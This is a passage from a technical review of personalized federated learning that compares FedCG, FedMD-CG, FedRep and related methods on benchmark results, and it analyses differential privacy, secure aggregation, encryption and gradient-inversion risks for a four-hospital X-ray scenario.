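*Choice Outweighs Effort* reports that uploading extractors only in selected rounds gave higher accuracy on clients' own kinds of data than uploading them in every round, though each upload still exposes the extractor.

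### Why the FedCG and FedMD-CG tests disagree

Wu and colleagues tested three evenly divided settings and three with domain shift. The gains below are in percentage points over local training.

| Data | Local accuracy | FedAvg | Head only | FedCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 clients | 79.66% | +3.31 | +2.29 | +4.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 clients | 40.90% | +6.33 | +3.77 | +6.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 clients | 40.65% | +8.96 | +5.35 | +8.50 |
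| Digit5, domain shift | 83.09% | +0.64 | −0.13 | +1.73 |
| Office-Caltech10, domain shift | 60.61% | +2.15 | +2.10 | +6.73 |
| DomainNet, domain shift | 48.33% | +0.78 | +0.28 | +1.57 |

FedCG had the highest accuracy of any method on all three domain-shift collections and beat local training for 12 of the 13 clients. Under the formula, its gain would be 200 to 310 percent of FedAvg's, but only because FedAvg gained so little, so percentage points of accuracy are more informative here.

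Luo and colleagues tested label skew with 20 clients for EMNIST (handwritten characters) and 10 for the other datasets. The number after each dataset's name is the Dirichlet parameter.

| Data | Local accuracy | FedAvg | LG-FedAvg | FedCG | FedMD-CG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 1.0 | 90.48% | +5.81 | +3.53 | +5.58 | +4.97 |
| EMNIST, 0.1 | 40.77% | +44.88 | +5.52 | +9.14 | +13.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1.0 | 74.19% | +6.80 | +2.84 | +0.73 | +4.81 |
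| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 37.71% | +21.58 | +1.18 | −2.74 | +4.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 49.83% | +1.85 | +0.28 | −10.44 | +4.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 40.92% | +1.92 | +0.57 | −10.48 | +5.38 |

On EMNIST, increasing the skew cut LG-FedAvg's share of the gain from 61 to 12 percent and FedMD-CG's from 86 to 30 percent. On Fashion-MNIST with strong skew, FedMD-CG kept 22 percent of the gain.

The disagreement comes partly from how the clients' data differ. Under domain shift, the images differ but the classes mean the same thing, so it makes sense for each client to learn its own extractor and share the head. Under label skew, the images look alike but the class proportions differ. Keeping the extractor local then means that clients share the head, which diverges most between them, and train separately the extractor, which they would benefit most from learning together.

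The papers also use different test sets. Wu and colleagues test each client on its own kind of image. Luo and colleagues divide the test set evenly, so a client is also tested on classes it may never have seen. On such a test set, a client that trains alone on four of ten equally common classes can score at most 40 percent. The choice of test set also changes how the two splits compare. FedPer, which uses the reverse split, kept none of FedAvg's gain on Fashion-MNIST with strong skew and did worse than LG-FedAvg. In the tests by Collins and colleagues, FedPer beat LG-FedAvg in every setting. A private head never learns classes missing from its client's data, which is a serious fault on an even test set but hardly matters on the client's own data.

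The appropriate test set depends on what the client needs to recognise. A phone that sorts its owner's photographs needs to recognise only what the owner photographs. A hospital needs to recognise diseases it hasn't treated before, and may have joined the federation partly for that reason, so results on even test sets matter to it.

On that measure, even 22 percent may overstate how well the split performs. FedAvg's 59.29 percent is the accuracy of the clients' own copies, apparently after further local training had biased them towards the local classes. The merged network scored 78.91 percent on the full test set, and a FedAvg client could use that network instead. Measured against it, FedMD-CG kept 12 percent of the gain and LG-FedAvg 3 percent.

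Luo and colleagues also report a "global accuracy" of 71.09 percent for FedMD-CG on the same data, compared with a local accuracy of 42.55 percent. They measure global accuracy on an average of the clients' complete networks, including the extractors. The protocol never uploads the extractors, so no participant would have this averaged network. When clients shared nothing during training, their averaged network still scored 56.34 percent, which is high enough to suggest that the clients started from the same weights. The four hospitals won't start from the same weights, so their accuracy could be lower.

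Label skew and the test set explain only part of the disagreement. In the later test, FedCG scored 10 points below local training on CIFAR-10 with a parameter of 10, where the clients' data are nearly alike. Wu and colleagues found it 7 to 9 points above local training in a similar setting, but their clients used a different generator and trained for up to 250,000 steps in total, compared with 5,000 in the later test. The server's distillation also hurt FedCG in the later test, and not only on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST with strong skew, replacing distillation with plain averaging raised its accuracy from 34.97 to 39.46 percent, just above local training. FedCG seems to depend on a well-trained generator, but no one has run both schemes with the same amount of training and a generator tuned for each.

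### Larger networks and newer benchmarks

*PFLlib* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a library of federated methods, and the version published in 2025 compares 20 of them under label skew. One test used both a four-layer network and a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | What clients share | Four-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
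| FedAvg | Everything | 19.46% | 19.45% |
| FedPer | Extractor | 33.84% | 38.45% |
| FedRep | Extractor | 37.27% | 39.95% |
| FedProto | Average features of each class | 31.21% | 26.38% |

FedProto's clients each train their whole network alone, guided by shared class averages. The larger network lowered their accuracy by almost 5 points but raised accuracy for FedPer and FedRep. That fits the concern that a client with little data can't train a deep extractor by itself, although FedBABU, which shares the extractor, also lost 2 points. The library includes LG-FedAvg, but the published comparison omits both it and local training. The comparison includes a version of FedGen that trains a single global model, which scored 18.53 percent with ResNet-18, slightly below FedAvg.

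Head sharing lets each client choose its own extractor architecture, as long as the features have the same length. With clients running anything from a four-layer network to ResNet-152, a shared head alone has usually done slightly better than a shared head with FedGen's generator. This result may not hold for FedCG or FedMD-CG, whose clients train the generators on their own features. Niu and Dong (2025) also allow different architectures in *Bridging Generalization Gap of Heterogeneous Federated Clients Using Generative Models*. Their clients share the means and covariances of their features and fine-tune their networks on synthetic data. Niu and Dong report higher accuracy on unseen data than earlier methods for mixed architectures.

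How the head is trained also matters under domain shift. *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew* (2026) gave all clients the same frozen extractor, then compared an ordinary federated head with the paper's own classifier calibration method. Calibration raised average accuracy from 63.02 to 73.01 percent on Office-Caltech10 and from 52.06 to 67.00 percent on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Private extractors might compensate for a poor head by adapting to it, but this experiment couldn't test that because its extractor was frozen and shared.

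The 10-point average gain on Office-Caltech10 also comes entirely from one of its four domains, photographs from a DSLR camera, where accuracy rose from 36.67 to 76.67 percent. The other three domains changed by about half a point or less. The two DSLR scores match 11 and 23 correct answers out of 30, so the whole gain may come from just 12 photographs. FedCG's largest lead is on the same collection, so anyone relying on that lead should first check the results for each client.

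If one head doesn't suit all clients, the server could average heads only within groups of similar clients. *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew* reports that, in a separate test with a frozen extractor, each group's head did better on its own domain than a single head shared by all clients. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026) found that clients with similar heads gained more from each other's extractors, partly because such clients tend to have overlapping labels. With four hospitals, though, a group might contain only one or two, which leaves little to learn from and makes each upload easier to isolate.

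### Baselines and test splits to require

A fair comparison gives every method the same data, architecture and tuning effort. These baselines separate the possible reasons for a good or bad score:

| Baseline | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Local training, run until it stops improving | Whether joining is worthwhile at all |
| FedAvg, before and after fine-tuning | How much accuracy the private extractor costs |
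| Head sharing at the same cut | Whether the generator justifies its upload |
| One average feature vector per class instead of a generator | Whether the generator does more than align the class centres |
| FedRep | How much a shared extractor would add if privacy didn't matter |
| A frozen public extractor with a shared head | Whether training private extractors is worth the trouble |

The evaluator should also check what each baseline uploads. *FedHPro* (2026) found that several methods designed to share only class-average features performed poorly that way, so its main comparison has them send model parameters too. The paper discloses this, but someone copying the scores could easily credit a method that shares only features with the accuracy of one that also shares model parameters.

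Each client needs at least two test sets, one with its own class proportions and one with all classes equally represented. On the balanced set, the evaluator should report accuracy separately for classes the client trained on and classes it lacked, since a single average doesn't show which group a scheme improved. On the set with the client's own proportions, plain accuracy can mislead. If 95 percent of a hospital's X-rays are healthy, a network that always predicts "healthy" scores 95 percent, so averaging the accuracies of the individual classes is more useful there. All of a patient's X-rays should go into either training or testing.

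Evaluators should report each client's score, the number of test images used, and how many clients did worse than they would have by training alone. They should choose the final round using separate validation images. Wu and colleagues report "the best test accuracy" over five random seeds. If that means they picked the best round by its test score, it favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates between rounds. Tests should also cover label skew and domain shift, both separately and together, because hospitals usually differ in both their patients and their machines.

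The evaluator should run a separate test for hospitals that join later. Under FedRep, a new hospital receives a trained extractor and trains only a head, which Collins and colleagues tested with 500 images per new client. Under the local-extractor split, the hospital receives a head and has to train an extractor from scratch, so the evaluator should measure how many images it needs to do better than it would by training alone.

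Each of the four hospitals can test its network on its own held-out patients, then on a shared set of public X-rays that covers every diagnosis and that no hospital used for training. The public set should include images from several makes of machine. If they all come from one make, the test will measure only how well each network handles that one make. The hospitals can't exchange networks to test them on each other's patients, because that would reveal the extractors they are trying to protect.

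## Add protection to the parts that are still shared

Clients can reduce what leaks from the head and the generator by adding noise, encrypting what they send, or sharing something else instead. Some of these measures work badly with a private extractor or a generator, so designers can't simply add them at the end.

### Why noise on the head alone guarantees nothing

DP-SGD, the usual way to train with differential privacy, caps the length of each record's gradient g_i at a limit C (clipping) and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum:

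noisy sum = Σ clip(g_i, C) + noise with standard deviation σC

Removing one record changes the sum by at most C, and the client chooses σ to hide a change of that size. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε over all the training steps.

Adding noise only when training the head gives no record-level guarantee if the extractor trains on the same records without noise, even though only the head leaves the device. The head's gradient for record i depends on the features E(x_i), and the extractor E depends on every record. Removing one patient therefore changes every other patient's features, and so changes every gradient in the sum.

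Suppose a batch has 16 records and C = 1. Removing one X-ray takes away a gradient of length at most 1, which the noise allows for. But if the change in the extractor also shifts each of the other 15 gradients by 0.1 in the same direction, the sum changes by up to 2.5. In the worst case, each of those 15 gradients has length 1 and reverses direction, moving by 2, and the sum changes by 31. Clipping can't prevent this, because it limits the length of each gradient but not how many of them change. The real effect may be much smaller, and the noise may still stop known attacks, but the accountant's ε would be wrong.

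There are three main ways to close this gap:

- **Add noise to everything.** The client clips each record's gradient over the extractor and head together. The guarantee then covers both, but the noise affects many more weights.
- **Freeze a public extractor.** Each record's features then depend only on that record, so noise on the head is enough. The extractor is no longer secret.
- **Clip and add noise to the whole upload.** This limits the influence of the client as a whole, however it trained its extractor.

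A generator has the same gap because it learns from features. FedCG's generator learns about real features only through the discriminator, so with a frozen extractor, adding noise to the discriminator's gradients would be enough to close the gap, as long as the generator's labels don't come from patients' records.

*FedHypeVAE* (Gupta and Sethi, 2026) shows how easily the gap can return even with a frozen public extractor. Its clients train a shared network that produces a feature generator for each client, and they clip that network's gradients and add noise to them. But each client also trains a local encoder and a private code on the same records without noise, so one record can again change every gradient. The printed formula avoids this problem by adding the noise after averaging the batch. An average of clipped gradients is never longer than the clipping limit C, so one record can change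 it by at most 2C, however much it changes the encoder and code. For a batch of 16, this is 16 times as much noise as DP-SGD normally adds, and an implementation that added only the usual amount would lose the guarantee.

### What the noise costs

Noise on m weights has a length of about σC√m, while B clipped gradients add up to at most BC. This gives a rough measure of the damage:

noise ÷ largest possible signal = σ√m / B

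With σ = 1 and FedCG's batches of 16, the ratio is 1.8 for LeNet-5's smallest head (850 weights) and 15.6 for the whole network. Batches of 256 lower these to 0.11 and 0.97. Differential privacy therefore distorts the gradient much less when few weights need noise and batches are large.

When clients add noise to whole uploads, B becomes the number of clients. With four hospitals and σ = 1, the noise is at least 7 times the largest possible signal for the 850-weight head, and 61 times for the head at FedCG's published cut. Eight hospitals would halve these ratios, and 10,000 phones would reduce the ratio for the 850-weight head to 0.003. This noise also hides whether a hospital took part, which is unnecessary for four hospitals that know one another.

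Who adds the noise also matters. *A New Federated Learning Framework Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual client-level methods send the server the original updates, so they don't protect against a curious server. If each of the four hospitals adds the full noise itself, the ratio doubles.

When Wu and colleagues added noise to FedAvg, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 47.23 percent to 37.5 percent with a variance of 0.001 and to 35.4 percent with a variance of 0.1. Clients training alone reached 40.90 percent, so with either amount of noise they would have done better not to join. The same was true on the digit and office photograph datasets. Wu and colleagues state neither a clipping limit nor a privacy budget, so the privacy guarantee the noise gave is unknown. They didn't test noise on FedCG itself.

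Guo and colleagues do state a privacy budget, ε = 4, and had the clients add the noise. With 20 clients and 600 CIFAR-10 images each, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 70.02 to 29.12 percent. CENTAUR, which shares a noisy extractor and keeps the heads private, reached 50.85 percent, compared with 65.47 percent for local training. If CENTAUR's heads trained on the same records without noise, its record-level guarantee has the gap described above.

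### Stopping an attack without a guarantee

Less noise can be enough to stop a particular attack. Kariyappa and colleagues tested this on the Cocktail Party Attack, which separates the mixed inputs in a gradient. They used batches of 8, scaled the gradient of a small fully connected network to length 1, and added noise. LPIPS measures how different two images look, so a higher score means a worse reconstruction.

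| Standard deviation of the noise | ε | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0.082 |
| 0.0001 | 6,056 | 0.474 |
| 0.001 | 607 | 0.721 |
| 0.01 | 61 | 0.723 |

Noise of 0.001 stopped the attack, and ten times as much made almost no further difference. But the privacy guarantee, ε = 607, is meaningless because it lets one record change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^607. The 0.001 setting is also a poor choice for a small head, because the total noise depends on the number of weights. Across that network's 3.2 million weights, the noise is 1.8 times as long as the gradient, but across an 850-weight head it would be only 0.03 times as long.

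Ren and Zhang (2026) analyse the trade-off between privacy and performance in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*. In their bounds for DP-SGD, doubling the noise doubles the attacker's minimum error, with high probability, but quadruples the possible drop in performance. The performance bound assumes a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks don't have. Their defence, NODE, adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so that training still moves in a useful direction. They report that it balances privacy and accuracy better than existing defences on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and chest X-rays.

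However, NODE can't provide differential privacy because it keeps the angle between the true and noisy gradients fixed. An attacker who knows that angle and every record but one could compute the gradient for each candidate for the missing record, then rule out almost every wrong candidate by checking the angle between its gradient and the noisy one.

Two defences from 2026 target split learning, where clients send features. In *Guarding the Middle*, Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan (2026) add noise to the images and average the features of several clients. This raised the reconstruction error by up to 50 percent, which lowers the PSNR by less than 2 dB. Adding noise to the images avoids the extractor gap, because the noise also protects everything computed from them. But for differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 270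 on a CIFAR-10 image whose pixels run from 0 to 1, which would leave nothing of the image.

*LightSplit* compresses the features with a fixed random projection, for example from 4,096 numbers to 128. It reports up to a sevenfold reduction in reconstruction while keeping 97.3 percent of the original accuracy, but gives no formal guarantee. A client could put the same projection between its private extractor and its head, so the head's gradient exposes fewer features. Nobody appears to have tested this. Cutting the network at a deeper layer would also reduce the number of features.

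### Secure aggregation and the generator

In the common version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds the mask to its upload, and the other subtracts it. If two hospitals have head weights of 5 and 3 and a mask of 40, the server receives 45 and −37. The server can't work out a hospital's weight from its upload alone, but the two uploads add up to 8, the correct total.

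The server could still estimate how many cases of a disease the four hospitals have in total, but not which hospital has them. The aggregated update can also leak features, so Kariyappa and colleagues conclude that aggregation needs to be combined with differential privacy.

Secure aggregation conflicts with FedCG because the server's distillation runs each client's head on features from that client's own generator. The server can't do this if it receives only sums of the clients' weights. Suppose one client's generator outputs 2 and its head multiplies by 3, while another's generator outputs 4 and its head multiplies by 1. The results are 6 and 4, which average 5. The averaged generator outputs 3 and the averaged head multiplies by 2, which gives 6 instead.

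The simplest solution is to drop distillation and only average, which did better than distillation in some of Luo and colleagues' tests. For FedCG, the server could instead send every client the same noise and labels, and each client could compute its own class scores and submit them through secure aggregation. This should work because FedCG's target is a weighted sum of those scores. With FedCG's 2,000 batches of 16 and ten classes, each client would send 320,000 numbers per round, about five times the number of weights in LeNet-5. No one has tested this, and it wouldn't work for FedMD-CG, which combines individual clients' heads and generators with the global ones, or for FedFG's screening, which checks each head separately.

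### Encrypting only the head

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers. Mazzone and colleagues built the SmartCryptNN framework, which uses it to hide chosen layers from everyone, including the clients that train them. All parties must cooperate to decrypt anything. The researchers measured the overhead with three parties, each with 30 images of handwritten digits, over 300 passes through the data.

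| Encrypted layers | Training time | Data sent and received per party |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 hours | 0.039 GB |
| Last layer | 726.7 hours | 980.8 GB |
| Last two layers | 1,504.1 hours | 1,988.8 GB |
| All three layers | 2,232.7 hours | 3,083.4 GB |

The last layer has only 210 weights, but encrypting it increased training time from about a minute to a month. Each prediction also took 23.5 seconds. SmartCryptNN is a prototype, and Mazzone and colleagues expect that others could make it much faster. They also suggest waiting to encrypt until membership starts to leak, which happened after about 90 passes in this test.

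Most of this overhead comes from training on encrypted weights. The hospitals could instead train their heads normally and encrypt only the uploads. The server would add the encrypted heads, and the hospitals would jointly decrypt the result. This should add far less overhead, since one encrypted message can hold thousands of numbers and the smallest LeNet-5 head has 850. With secure aggregation the server sees the total, but here the server would see the total only if a hospital passed it on. However, the server could only average the heads, because distillation would again require calculations on encrypted networks.

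### Sharing a hypernetwork instead

HyperFL, a scheme by Guo and colleagues, uses neither noise nor encryption. Each client has a private embedding v of 64 numbers, which a hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights) turns into the weights of that client's extractor. The client uploads only the hypernetwork and keeps v and the head on the device.

In the CIFAR-10 test with 20 clients, HyperFL reached 73.03 percent accuracy, 3 percentage points more than FedAvg without noise. On handwritten characters, a HyperFL round took 37 seconds, compared with 23 for FedAvg and about 200 for the methods with noise. A gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10 scored 8.35 dB against HyperFL and 16.16 dB against FedAvg.

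The server can recover v with the division attack. The hypernetwork's first layer is fully connected and takes v as its input, so dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives v. A larger batch doesn't help, because v is the same for every image. The server can then run the hypernetwork on v to get the extractor's weights. Guo and colleagues argue that the server can't recover v, because the search for it would need the private head, but the division attack needs neither a search nor the head.

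The upload also contains the extractor's gradient. The hypernetwork's last layer computes the extractor's weights as θ = W·a + b, where a is the hidden layer's output, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to b as with respect to θ. This result comes from algebra rather than an experiment, and it assumes one step of plain gradient descent and layers with biases. Several local steps would make it approximate, as they do for any upload. Until someone shows otherwise, designers should assume that HyperFL reveals as much as the reverse split.

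### Which measure for which threat

| Threat | Measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The server learns one hospital's labels or features | Secure aggregation | The server can't distil from individual generators or screen uploads |
| The server attacks the combined upload | Encrypted uploads, with joint decryption of the average | The server can only average, and every hospital must help to decrypt |
| Other hospitals attack the shared head | Training on an encrypted head | About a month for 210 weights in SmartCryptNN |
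| Anyone infers a patient's membership or attributes | DP-SGD on the whole network, or on the head of a frozen public extractor | Accuracy, and with a public extractor also its secrecy |
| Anyone infers that a hospital took part | Noise on the whole upload | Noise at least 7 times the signal with four hospitals |
| The generator memorises a patient's features | Leave it out, or train it with noise on a frozen extractor | Accuracy |
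| Class counts reveal a rare diagnosis | Send no counts, and merge very small classes | The network can't distinguish the merged diagnoses |

### A choice for the four hospitals

The hospitals want to hide whether a patient was in the training data, even if the server colludes with one of them. Secure aggregation isn't enough, because that hospital can subtract its own upload from the total. Only differential privacy guarantees a limit on what the server and that hospital can infer about a patient.

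The hospitals should therefore start with a frozen public extractor, share only the head and leave out the generator. With a ResNet-18 extractor and ten diagnoses, the head has 5,130 weights. The hospitals should combine all of a patient's X-rays into one gradient before clipping it. Otherwise, a patient with five X-rays could influence the total five times as much as the noise is calibrated for.

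Because the head is so small, the hospitals can combine their gradients after every step. If they use secure aggregation, each can add only part of the noise. For a total variance of σ²C², each of the four hospitals would normally add a quarter. But a hospital that colludes with the server could subtract its own noise, so each should add a third, which leaves the full variance from the other three. The standard deviation of the total noise is then about 15 percent above the target of σC. If each hospital added the full variance itself, it would be twice the target.

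With σ = 1 and 64 patients per hospital in each step, the noise is about a third of the largest possible signal. If the hospitals trained the whole ResNet-18 this way, the noise would be about 15 times the largest possible signal.

This choice means the extractor is no longer secret, but the guarantee doesn't depend on keeping it secret. The hospitals will probably lose some accuracy, especially on rare diagnoses, because noise that hides one patient also hides most of what the network could learn from that patient. They should compare the result with private extractors trained with noise at the same ε, and with each hospital training alone.

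If neither private version beats training alone, they could keep their extractors private and use secure aggregation without noise. They would then have no guarantee against membership inference and would have to rely on their own audits.
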